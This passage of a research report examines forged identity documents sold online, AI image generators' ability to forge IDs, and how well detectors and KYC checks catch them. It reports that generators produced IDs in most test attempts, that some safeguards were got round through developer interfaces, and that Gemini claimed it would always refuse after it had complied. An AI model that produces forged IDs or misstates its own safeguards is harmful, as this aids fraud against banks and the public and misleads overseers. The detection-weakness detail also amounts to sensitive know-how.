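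Cox reports that North Koreans working remotely under false identities, often in IT jobs with Western firms, used OnlyFake. Antipov traces this claim to a letter that a group of United Nations experts sent the site in February 2024. According to the letter, the workers used the site's fake passports and licences to register on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services. Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they asked for. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention North Korea, so the claim rests on the experts' letter and press reports, not on a court finding.

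In a separate case, Oleksandr Didenko, also Ukrainian, pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme that sold stolen American identities to North Korean IT workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*. The case shows that such workers buy false identities, but not that they bought them from OnlyFake.

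### VerifTools

A competitor, VerifTools, may have been the larger business. Its documents cost as little as $9 and covered all 50 US states and several foreign countries. The FBI opened its investigation in August 2022, when it learned of a plot to break into cryptocurrency accounts with stolen personal details. Agents bought fake New Mexico licences through the site. In August 2025 the authorities seized two marketplace domains and a blog, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, announced in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. Dutch police took two physical and 21 virtual servers from a data centre in Amsterdam, SecurityWeek reported.

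The FBI linked about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds to VerifTools, more than five times what Nazarenko forfeited. If every document had sold at the lowest price, that would be about 710,000 documents, but the authorities did not publish a count and many may have sold for more. VerifTools seems to have used even less AI than OnlyFake. Vinogradov found traces of standard image-editing software in the files of its public samples, which reused a fixed set of templates and a few backgrounds.

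Cyber Daily's *US and Dutch authorities seize fake ID marketplace VerifTools* (2025) reported that VerifTools appeared to resurface soon after the authorities seized its domains. OnlyFake also survived its exposure, and its website was still online when Nazarenko pleaded guilty, although Frank on Fraud doubted that it could still deliver. A seller who keeps copies of the templates can reopen at a new address within days. Resistant AI estimated that hundreds of sites, perhaps thousands, offer similar services, and Indra found that many of them had more templates or more visitors than OnlyFake.

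### What each fake costs

By 2023 OnlyFake had moved to selling in packages. Indra lists the prices, which work out as follows:

| Documents | Price | Price per document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $99 | $9.90 |
| 50 | $249 | $4.98 |
| 150 | $499 | $3.33 |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $1.50 |

The seller could offer such discounts because nearly all the work went into the template, and each additional licence cost almost nothing to make. By comparison, a forger who spent a week on each passport would need about 19 years to make a thousand. OnlyFake still depended on a skilled forger, but its buyers did not need to be skilled or to know a forger.

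At $1.50 a picture, a buyer can also afford to fail often. If software let through forgeries at NIST's 10% limit, a package of 1,000 would yield about 100 accepted documents, at $15 each. That yield is a rough upper estimate, because a flaw in the template could get the whole batch rejected, and the service may also check for a live person or look up the applicant's details. Resistant AI warns, however, that criminals can fill a spreadsheet with leaked personal data and add generated faces, so that the details match the records even though the document is false.

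The fakes did not have to be especially good to beat some automated checks. When Au10tix, another detection company, ran a few through its own system, the first layer of checks flagged them on four different issues. Ofer Friedman, an executive there, told Biometric Update that their quality did not match the hype, but that the researchers were surprised to learn that the fakes had beaten other automated systems. Au10tix has an interest in the comparison, but independent research also found weak checks. For *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, researchers submitted clearly fake licences, and four of the eight operators were vulnerable. Age checks for websites are usually less demanding than a bank's checks, so the result does not carry over directly to banks.

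According to *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026), by September 2026 criminals were selling complete "synthetic identities", invented people with the materials to pass a KYC check, from $200. That is more than 13 times OnlyFake's price for a single picture. If the two prices are comparable, the document photograph is now a small part of the cost of a synthetic identity.

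## What public image generators can and cannot forge

OnlyFake's customers depended on a seller who had built the templates. In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and founding partner at the investment firm SMOK Ventures, suggested that an ordinary chatbot could replace the seller. He used OpenAI's ChatGPT to make a picture of his own passport in five minutes, and wrote on X that most automated KYC systems would probably accept it. *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport* (Paganini, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "any verification flow relying on images as 'proof' is now officially obsolete". Musielak said the same of selfies, both photos and videos.

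Musielak posted the picture but did not send it to a bank. The Times of India reported that the picture had passed the checks at Revolut, a payments company, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and other outlets repeated the story. L33tz, in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, reports that Musielak said he "never tested this passport against any KYC system" and was sure that no proper check would accept it. His original post had made a much stronger claim. His firm had invested in a digital identity company, which he recommended in the same post, so he had a commercial interest in that claim.

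The demonstration showed that a general-purpose chatbot could draw a passport that looked right on a screen. It did not attempt the harder parts of a fraud, because Musielak used his own name and face. A service that looked up the details would have found a real person, and his selfie would have matched the portrait. Imitators soon posted fake Indian identity cards, according to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*. Within hours of Musielak's post, ChatGPT began refusing similar requests, and some of the documents it made afterwards had words such as "sample" across them.

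### Which generators will draw an identity document

The refusals either did not last or were too narrow. In 2026, AI or Not, which sells software for detecting AI-generated images, tested 16 image generators from 14 companies using requests that people had shared on X since late April. In 69 of 75 attempts, the generator produced a passport, driver's licence or identity card. The documents covered 17 countries and the 16 most populous US states.

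The title of the company's press release, *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), misdescribes the 92%, which is the share of attempts that produced a document. The figure can't be a share of 16 models, because 15 of them would be 94% and 14 would be 88%.

The figure also includes bad forgeries. According to AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), testers graded an image as high-fidelity if it had no noticeable defects and low-fidelity if it had visible ones, such as wrong fonts or garbled microprint. Only five models produced high-fidelity documents: ChatGPT, Recraft v4, Google's Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra, and xAI's Grok. AI or Not's announcements do not give the number of high-fidelity images among the 69. The audit also averaged fewer than five attempts per model, which is too few to rank the generators.

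The testers tried the models through their consumer apps and, where possible, through the developer interfaces that let other companies' software call a model directly. ChatGPT and Recraft refused to draw identity documents for children in their apps, but both drew them through the developer interface. Gemini, Grok and Imagen 4 Ultra drew them in the consumer version too. AI or Not concludes that some makers have put safeguards in the app that should be around the model. But its testers reached the developer versions of ChatGPT and Recraft through an intermediary platform, whose settings may explain part of the difference.

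AI or Not profits if banks believe that fakes are widespread and that its detector stops them. It reports that the detector caught every fake in the audit, but gives no BPCER (the rate of false alarms on genuine documents), without which the result means little. The company acknowledges the audit's main limit, which is that human reviewers judged the images by eye and nobody submitted them to a verification system. The audit therefore shows that fakes are easy to obtain, but not that banks accept them.

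Dismislab, a research group that does not sell a detector, found similar gaps in a smaller test. Abrar, in *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, describes how its researchers gave four chatbots the same sample of a Bangladeshi identity card, a stock photograph and invented personal details:

- Gemini changed the photo, names and number without any warning, but at one point it also wrote the holder's signature in the space for the issuing official's.
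- Grok complied too, but it stretched the portrait and gave the man folded arms.
- ChatGPT refused to change the names, then included the new ones in a later image anyway.
- Claude, made by Anthropic, put conspicuous white boxes over the old text, warned repeatedly that forgery could be illegal, and refused to change the signature.

The researchers then tried cards from Malaysia and Arizona with the names and photographs of two well-known politicians. This time Claude refused and ChatGPT changed only the photo, while Gemini and Grok again produced altered cards. When the researchers later asked Gemini whether it would make a fake identity card, it answered that it would always refuse, which shows that a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of how they work.

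Dismislab did not test its images on a verification system either. But a human reviewer who sees only a picture may not notice that it is AI-generated. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Amreeta Das finds that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but did little better than chance with models released since 2025. These results are for ordinary people and AI images in general, and a trained reviewer who knows what a document should look like may do better.

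### What a document examiner sees

In early 2026, Vinogradov tested public image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen, as well as Google's Nano Banana. The four tasks were generating a document from scratch, placing a finished document image in a realistic scene, replacing a portrait, and adding text in the style of the card. The test material included plastic cards and identity documents that he owned. He inspected the results as a document examiner would, looking for signs of the process an issuer uses to make a real card.

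The documents generated from scratch were the worst. Much of their text was meaningless, and the cards looked too clean or slightly like cartoons. Several models added a bear when he asked for a Californian licence.

The models did better when they started from an existing image, but they still lost fine detail. Microtext became unreadable or turned into invented symbols that resembled letters. Security patterns, the fine lines in a document's background, were smoothed out or missing, especially where they crossed the portrait. Laser engraving, which darkens the plastic itself, gives a portrait a matt surface with high contrast and some variation in depth. The generated versions looked like grey digital photographs with an even, artificial grain. Inkjet printing leaves irregular specks of ink, but the imitations had a uniform texture with no visible dots.

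Even when Vinogradov restricted a model to editing the portrait area, it altered the texture of the whole card and deformed genuine text nearby.

A likely cause is that many generators work on a compressed version of the picture. Stable Diffusion 2, one of the models he used, compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels from 192 colour values to 4 numbers, makes its changes to the compressed version, and then expands the result into a picture. If a licence fills an image 1,024 pixels wide, a microprinted letter 0.3 millimetres high is less than 4 pixels tall, which is smaller than one block. The model has to reconstruct the letter's shape from too little information, even in parts of the picture that nobody asked it to change. Newer models keep more numbers for each block, so they should produce finer detail.

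The study is qualitative, and its single author chose the examples and reports no error rates. It also predates ChatGPT Images 2.0, one of the strongest generators in AI or Not's audit. But the faults also appear in a separate collection of AI-edited cards, where Das and colleagues describe mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and incomplete backgrounds. They add that some of the edits could pass a casual inspection.

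AI or Not and Vinogradov disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they applied different standards. The company's reviewers asked whether an image looked like a passport, while Vinogradov asked whether it looked like a photograph of a passport made by a passport office. Current generators can often meet the first standard but never met the second in his tests, so he considers them a limited threat to services that examine material and texture.

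Vinogradov notes that the flaws are visible only in a good picture, because blur, low resolution, compression and poor light hide both the texture of a genuine card and its absence from a false one. A service that accepts poor photographs, perhaps to avoid turning away honest customers with old phones, therefore loses the evidence that would expose a forgery. He also does not think the generators' limits are fundamental, since a determined forger could use existing image-processing methods to imitate some of the missing texture or hide signs of digital origin.

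He adds that false documents have already passed some real checks, which suggests that some services judge little more than general appearance. Generators can imitate that, so the missing texture makes no difference to these services' checks.

### Wrong letters

Wrong letters are easier to notice than wrong texture because they remain visible in any image clear enough to read. Das and colleagues had a generator fill in fields on identity documents by inpainting, which redraws a selected part of an image. Across 200 attempts, the lettering was correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. The failures included invented characters, missing strokes and letters that ran together, and complex personal names came out particularly badly.

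The test was small, and the survey does not name the model or give the number of attempts in each script. If the attempts were split equally among the scripts, about four of 67 succeeded in Bengali. Even so, the gap between English and the other scripts is too large to be chance. Verifiers can look for malformed characters in Bangladeshi or Chinese documents, but forged Virginia licences rarely contain them.

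Image generators have become better at rendering text, but newer models still make mistakes. The benchmark *WeGenBench* (June 2026) describes text as still a significant challenge, particularly in scripts other than English and in images that contain many separate pieces of text. *UltraText Bench* (October 2026) tested 24 model configurations on 432 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, for text-heavy scenes such as signs and invoices. An AI model scored the results. One generator, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 86.5 on the easiest English requests and 42.9 on the hardest.

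The benchmark's easy requests are probably a better guide to identity documents. One of them, a bakery shopfront, contains 423 characters, probably at least as much readable text as a driver's licence. Z-Image-Turbo scored 3.81 points higher for clarity than its base version but 14.76 points lower for fidelity, so its text looked cleaner but was more often wrong. The real error rates may be higher than the scores imply, because AI models that read the text for scoring can silently correct a misspelt word. Neither benchmark covers Bengali.

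A passport's machine-readable zone includes check digits calculated from the other characters. An image generator that draws plausible digits without doing the arithmetic will usually get them wrong, and simple software can detect the mismatch even if the spelling is perfect. Template services such as OnlyFake do not have this weakness, and they don't depend on a generator to draw Chinese or Bengali characters either.

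### Refusals and blocked images

Companies that run image generators try to stop forgeries before they reach the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards for the successor to the version that AI or Not tested. A language model first refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies. Another model then checks the user's text and any uploaded pictures, and can stop the process before an image is generated. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it. Checking uploaded pictures is especially important for documents, because Dismislab's alterations all began with an image of a card.

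OpenAI tested the whole system with requests designed to produce forbidden images. The results for the main model were:

| Requests | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system card has no row for identity documents. Forgery probably belongs under nonviolent wrongdoing, although the card does not specify this. The percentages in the last column are low partly because many requests led to a harmless image. Among the remaining requests, about one in 21 got an unsafe image past the filters, and in the wrongdoing category more than one in five did. None of the differences in unsafe images between this version and its predecessor was statistically significant, so the results provide no evidence that the new version stops more forgeries.

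OpenAI's figures are consistent with AI or Not's 92%, because OpenAI tested a broad mixture of forbidden subjects while AI or Not asked only for identity documents. A published refusal rate for passports and licences would show how well the filters work on them.

A forbidden document is harder to recognise than a banknote. Copiers detect a fixed mark, the EURion circles, whereas OpenAI's monitor has to classify each image, and many lawful pictures, such as specimens, film props and training material, look like identity documents. OpenAI's filters also apply only to its own service. Several of the models that Vinogradov tested are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without going through the maker.

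### What a missing watermark proves

OpenAI also marks the images it releases. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to the file saying which tool made it. The record is separate from the picture, so converting the file to another format can remove it. Google DeepMind's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself, and Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that it survives cropping and ordinary editing. OpenAI adds SynthID to images from ChatGPT and its developer interface. For the previous version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions an invisible watermark and internal tools for checking an image's origin.

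In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check an image for a SynthID watermark. It recognises images from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. When Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, the site reported no watermark and added that the image might come from a company outside the scheme or have been made before a member adopted it.

A customer's genuine photograph of a licence has no watermark, and neither does a forgery made in Photoshop or with a generator that doesn't add one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 document photographs are AI forgeries, that half of these come from tools that add a watermark, and that a checker finds 90% of the watermarks. It catches 9 forgeries and leaves 11 among the other 991 pictures. A picture that passes the check has a 1.1% chance of being an AI forgery, against 2% before the check. The benefit would be smaller in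 practice, because forgers who know about the watermark can choose a generator without one.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that an AI tool made or changed the image. An honest customer could add the same watermark by using such a tool to brighten a dark photograph of a real licence. A bank that finds one therefore has good reason to ask for a new picture, but much less reason to accuse the customer of fraud.

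The checking tools are also flawed. Some companies must now offer the public a way to detect their images, but Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the providers it examined did not appear to have one. Only one of the tools it found recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Marks also don't help if the recipient ignores them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an earlier test of more than 200 AI images and videos on social networks that had promised to label such material. The best two networks labelled 67% of it, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Das and colleagues advise verifiers not to rely on these marks, because they may be removed, lost or ignored.

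### The share of detected fakes made with AI

Image generators probably produced only a small share of the false documents that verification companies caught in 2025. Sumsub's *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) attributes 2% of the fakes the company detected to tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. This low figure is more believable because Sumsub sells identity checks and has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The figure covers only six months, all before ChatGPT Images 2.0.

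ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 11.9% of deepfake fraud in 2025 involved documents, with the rest using other methods such as face swaps. Sumsub's 2% is a share of all false documents, including those made without AI, so both figures could be right.

Sumsub's figure counts only forgeries that fail its check, so it may be too low if AI-generated documents pass more often than other fakes. Sumsub can count a detected fake as AI-made only if something in the image reveals its origin. A template with a generated portrait might be counted as AI-made or not. The figure could also be too high, because beginners who try a chatbot may submit crude images that are easy to catch.

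Detection software would have to miss a very large number of AI forgeries for them to make up most of the fakes submitted. If 20 of 1,000 detected fakes were made with AI, and the software caught 95% of ordinary forgeries but only 60% of AI forgeries, about 33 AI forgeries and 1,032 others would have been submitted, a 3% share for AI. If the software caught only 10% of AI forgeries, 200 would have been submitted, or 16% of the total. Even on that assumption, most of the fakes submitted to Sumsub in 2025 were made without AI.

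## How well software detects forged document images

Sumsub could count only the forgeries its software caught. Outsiders have difficulty learning what such software misses because verification companies rarely publish their error rates. Most of the public evidence comes from academic tests of free detectors and general AI models, usually on documents researchers made for the tests. US government agencies have also tested a few commercial products.

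### What detectors look for

Many detectors search for signs that the camera photographed a copy. A photograph of a screen combines two grids, the screen's pixels and the camera's. If the screen has 10 pixels per millimetre and the camera takes 11 samples per millimetre, the picture contains a false ripple that repeats once every millimetre. Software finds the ripple by breaking the image down into waves of different spacings, where it shows up as a spike at one spacing. A printed copy has a regular pattern of ink dots, which software can find the same way.

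Other detectors examine image noise. Imperfections in a camera's sensor and the processing inside the phone leave faint noise in every photograph, and this noise is similar throughout an unedited picture. A pasted-in portrait carries noise from another camera, or no camera noise if a generator made it. TruFor, a public detector that many researchers use as a starting point, extracts the noise, marks regions that look out of place and gives the whole image a score.

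Software can also look for signs of forgery in a document's lettering and data. It can measure the height, spacing and stroke width of the characters, and check that each one exists in its script, which image generators often get wrong in languages other than English. It can also check whether the fields contradict one another. For example, if a card's expiry date is earlier than its issue date, the card is forged or the software has misread it. This check misses forgeries with consistent dates.

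Detectors that look for signs of copying fail against injected images, because a file that nobody has printed or shown on a screen has no ripples or ink dots. Noise analysis can work if part of the image is authentic, but a fully generated image has no authentic part to compare against. For such images, Das and colleagues recommend checking features that do not depend on a physical object, such as whether the layout follows the issuer's template and whether the fields are consistent with each other.

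### Nine models and 140 forged cards

Das and colleagues also ran their own test in their 2026 survey. They made 140 false identity cards, using generative editing for the faces and text, and printed them on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices, producing 560 attack images, and took 136 images of genuine documents under matching conditions.

Nine publicly available models classified the images. Four were general AI models from OpenAI and Google, which had no special training and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Researchers had trained the other five on public collections of forged documents. The table shows each model's errors at its default threshold, its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal), and its BPCER at the threshold that lets through only 1% of the forgeries.

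| Model | APCER | BPCER | Equal error rate | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2 | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% |
| AS-DPAD | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 79.41% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% |
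| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% |
| Two-Branch | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 100.00% |

At the default threshold, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. According to the survey's abstract, even the strongest models accepted more than 25%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted slightly less. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine documents, but it accepted more than a third of the forgeries. When the share of forgeries accepted (APCER) was held to 1%, every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents, and two rejected all of them.

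Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with forged documents, and relies on GPT-5 alone:

| Setting | Forgeries accepted | Genuine customers rejected | Forgers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 37 | 582 | about 1 in 10 |
| APCER held to 10% | 10 | 2,621 | about 1 in 30 |
| APCER held to 1% | 1 | 7,746 | about 1 in 79 |

If a clerk needs five minutes to review each rejection, the default setting creates 54 hours of work and the strictest one 654 hours. None of the nine models could keep both kinds of error within NIST's 10% limit at any threshold, because the lowest equal error rate was 13.77%.

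The test was small. One per cent of 560 images is fewer than six, and each card appears in four of them, so two unusually good forgeries could have set the strictest threshold. GPT-5's BPCER is based on eight rejected images out of 136, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have the same APCER, and their scores for the forgeries have the same average and spread to three decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row may contain a copying error.

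The researchers ran the general models on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. The researchers did not test any commercial document checkers. The forgeries were physical cards, so the results do not show how the models would handle uploaded files like those OnlyFake sold. Das and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and it supports their conclusion that none of these models is reliable enough to work alone.

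### FantasyID and the DeepID challenge

EdgeDoc and Sunlight had been trained to detect a different kind of forgery, using FantasyID, a public collection of invented identity cards from Idiap, a Swiss research institute. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FantasyID* that researchers have few real examples because the law restricts tampering with official documents and publishing personal data. Several older collections were built from official specimens with the word "specimen" erased, so even their "genuine" images contain edits.

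For FantasyID, researchers designed 13 card templates in ten languages, added random personal details and photographs of real people, and printed 362 plastic cards. They captured each card with two phones and an office scanner, producing 1,086 genuine images. They then made forgeries by swapping faces or redrawing text in the image files, as in an injection attack. A printed plastic card is therefore labeled genuine in FantasyID but forged in the nine-model benchmark, where EdgeDoc and Sunlight did about as well as chance.

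Korshunov and colleagues tried four public detectors on FantasyID without further training. They set each detector's threshold on one part of the collection so that 10% of forgeries would pass, then applied it to cards with new designs. TruFor rejected 62% of the genuine cards, its extension MMFusion rejected 48%, and the other two rejected more than 92%.

Given one genuine card and one with altered text, TruFor gave the genuine card the better score more than 99% of the time, but its threshold for flagging a forgery was wrong for the new designs. A bank that starts accepting a new country's licence has the same problem, and can correct the threshold only if it already has examples of the new card.

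Swapped faces were harder to detect than text edits. TruFor accepted only 0.1% of one set of text edits as genuine, but 34.7% of the swapped faces. The face-swapping software blurred the edge of the new face into the picture, which removed the sharp boundary that TruFor is good at finding. The two weakest detectors shrank and cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the shrinking probably weakened the traces of small text edits.

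The same institute ran a public competition on FantasyID in 2025. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025), in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, report that 26 teams entered and six beat TruFor at telling forged images from genuine ones. The organisers tested the entries on FantasyID and on a private set of 20,000 genuine and manipulated images of real documents, held by the verification company PXL Vision. They scored the entries using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses forgeries or raises false alarms.

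| Entry | F1 on FantasyID | F1 on real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| AG (EdgeDoc) | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| TruFor | 0.807 | 0.662 |

Sunlight, a team from Sun Yat-sen University in China, was almost perfect on the invented cards but did worse than two other teams on the real ones. UAM-Biometrics, from Madrid, had the opposite result. Its training method penalised the detector for drifting too far from the original TruFor, which may have kept it from fitting the invented cards too closely.

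The organisers also changed one field on real documents (the date of birth, the expiry date or one of the names) and smoothed the edges of the change. No team did better than chance on these images. In a separate track, teams had to mark the edited pixels, and they did poorly when the edited area was small. A human reviewer who receives an alarm without a location has to search the whole document.

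Checking whether a document's dates made sense helped very little. One team added six such tests, along with simple measures of edges and fonts, and raised TruFor's overall score from 0.706 to 0.709. Most of the forged dates were probably plausible, as a real forger's would be.

### The identity-card competitions

The International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) has hosted a competition on forged identity cards every year since 2024. Two German research institutions and Facephi, a Spanish company that sells identity checks, organise it. The competition covers photographs of printed copies, cards shown on screens, and cards with replaced faces or text, but not injection attacks.

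*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a test set of 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. Some teams trained only on 12,000 images that the organisers had made from invented identities. The best of them had an equal error rate of 11.34%, and it rejected 61% of genuine documents when the share of forgeries accepted as genuine (APCER) was held to 1%. Other teams could use any data they had. The winner among these, the American company Incode, trained on about 130,000 images of authentic documents and 88,000 forgeries. It had an equal error rate of 6.36% and rejected 23% of genuine documents at the same APCER.

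The 2024 winner had an equal error rate of 21.87% on the same test set, so detectors improved. The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because teams could submit several models and the organisers reported only each team's best. Some models also needed one or two minutes per image, which is too slow for a customer waiting to open an account.

Private data did not help every team. Idiap added about 48,000 genuine documents, mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours, to the organisers' training set. The resulting entry had an equal error rate of 31.94% on the Latin American cards, against 14.12% for Idiap's entry trained on the organisers' images alone. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the organisers counted 8,000 of the same 23,851 images as genuine for teams limited to synthetic data and 5,000 for the others. The 3,000 images they counted differently appear to be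 cards printed on plastic. The following year's rules, for IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026, explicitly counted printed plastic cards as genuine in the synthetic track and as attacks in the open one.

*The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incode won both tracks in 2026. The competition ranks teams by a weighted average of BPCER, the share of genuine documents rejected, measured with APCER, the share of attacks accepted, held to 10%, 5% and 1%. The 1% setting gets half the weight. Lower scores are better, and Incode scored 27.82% in the synthetic track and 68.71% in the open one. Even the best entry in the open track therefore rejected most genuine documents when its threshold was set to stop nearly all attacks.

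The winning error score in the 2026 competition was lower than in 2025 in the synthetic track (40.48% in 2025) but higher in the open track (14.76% in 2025), although Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* describes error rates as falling in both. The 2026 competition included passports for the first time and was probably harder, in which case the two years' scores can't be compared. Facephi also acknowledges that no system yet has a low error rate on documents from all countries.

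### Why public results do not carry over

*Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), a systematic review of research since 2020, uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between detectors tested on large private collections and those tested on public ones. Das and colleagues use the same term. Only one of the public collections they list contains anything from real identity documents, and it consists of anonymised patches from the cards of 30 people in Spain. The others use printed mock-ups or fully synthetic images.

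A mock-up has no genuine hologram, laser engraving or security printing. A detector trained on mock-ups cannot learn what those features look like in a photograph, and it may learn to accept what a forger with a card printer produces. It may also learn accidental patterns from the way researchers built the collection. The Sunlight team noticed that FantasyID's genuine training images had light JPEG compression while its forgeries had heavy compression. A detector could do well by measuring compression alone, but would then reject honest customers whose phone or messaging app had compressed the photo. Sunlight varied the compression during training to avoid this.

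Detection accuracy also varies by country. Panama's cards were the hardest in both tracks of the 2025 competition, and the organisers' training images included none from Panama. A few genuine examples can help a good deal. Das and colleagues cite a study by Rocamora and others in which genuine cards from only 50 people in a new country lowered the average equal error rate to 3.10%, though only against printed and displayed copies.

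*IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that adjusts features such as fonts, noise and image quality so that, as nearly as possible, synthetic documents look like real ones and existing detectors classify both the same way. This agreement matters because a bank testing a detector on synthetic documents wants to know how it would have judged real ones. With as few as two real samples, IDSPACE improved the agreement by 15% to 45% over earlier methods. The researchers released 359,240 synthetic documents of ten European types.

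IDSPACE does not remove the gap. It needs detectors already trained on the kind of document in question, and at least one of its comparisons uses mock-ups from MIDV-2020 in place of real documents. Its forgeries include rewritten text and fields moved between cards, but not replaced faces or cards generated entirely by a model.

### US government tests of commercial products

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the most demanding public test of commercial document-checking software, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The Transportation Security Administration, a federal forensic laboratory and NIST helped develop it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of the seven vendors' products in the document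 test, one met the target for stopping forgeries and another met the target for accepting genuine documents. Several were highly ineffective, and none was robust.

The DHS test ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, according to Microblink's *Reviewing the DHS Testing of Deepfake Solutions*. Microblink, which sold one of the seven products tested, says nearly half of them did no better than chance. The company benefits if its competitors look bad, but its description fits Biometric Update's account.

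The vendors' claims about their own results are harder to check because DHS published the results without company names. Microblink announced that it alone had met all the performance thresholds, but Biometric Update reports that different vendors met the security and usability targets. These accounts may refer to different thresholds. Incode also said it was among the top performers. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* gives a false rejection rate of 3.15% for genuine documents. At that rate, the bank with 10,000 applications would turn away about 312 honest customers, roughly half as many as with GPT-5 at its default threshold.

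An average can hide large differences between groups of customers. A product that rejects 5% of honest applicants overall might reject 4% of nine-tenths of them and 14% of the rest. The US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, studied this between August 2023 and April 2024. Xie and colleagues report that 3,991 participants from five racial and ethnic groups used mobile devices to photograph their identity documents and faces for commercial verification services.

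Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that in earlier work by government and academic researchers, probably this study, only two of five commercial products gave equitable results across racial and ethnic groups. These products handled the whole process, including comparing the face with the document, so the result does not show that the document check caused the differences. The article also warns, based on DHS's research, against assuming that rejected applicants are fraudulent. In the GPT-5 example, nine out of ten rejected applicants were honest even at the default threshold.

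### The vendors' reply

Companies that sell detectors argue that public tests understate how well their products work in service. Incode points out that in the 2026 competition it could not control how people took the pictures, which documents appeared or how the forgers attacked, and says that in production it controls all three. It can control how its app takes a picture, and its customers can limit which documents they accept, but no company controls how forgers attack. Microblink's *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* makes nearly the opposite point, that models in production constantly encounter data unlike their training data.

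The 2025 IJCB competition is good independent evidence that training on large private image collections helps. In the open track, Incode's entry and the organisers' model, which had trained on about 268,000 private images, each had an equal error rate less than a third of any other team's. The DeepID results also support Incode, whose score fell less on real documents than most rivals' scores did. Both tests used cards from a limited set of countries, and Incode's poor score in the 2026 open track suggests that the advantage shrinks when the documents and attacks change.

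Incode overstates its record when it says it is the only team to have beaten the organisers' baseline model in the open track in all three years. Tapia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the baselines had significantly outperformed every entry in 2024.

Vendors also use signals from outside the image, such as the device an applicant used, records held by the issuer, and similarities between applications. The DeepID and IJCB organisers ran the entries on isolated machines and gave them only images, so the results are not evidence for or against the value of these signals. The best evidence for comparing applications comes from a study by Li and others, which Das and colleagues summarise. The researchers grouped 20,448 images of Canadian identity documents by similarity and found 276 fraudulent ones, 222 of which had been missed by detectors already in use. This supports the vendors' claim that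 comparison helps.

Signals from the device can't catch every forgery. Xie and colleagues, citing a fraud survey by the verification company Onfido, note that an attacker can make a convincing physical forgery and photograph it with the genuine app on a real phone. The device and the file will then pass inspection, and the decision again depends on what software can detect in the picture.

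## Holograms inspected over video in Germany

The detectors in those tests mostly analysed still pictures, in which a hologram appears only as a patch of colour. German banks can use VideoIdent, a remote check that shows more of the hologram. A trained agent on a live video call watches the customer tilt the card and checks how the security features change.

### Why a hologram changes when it tilts

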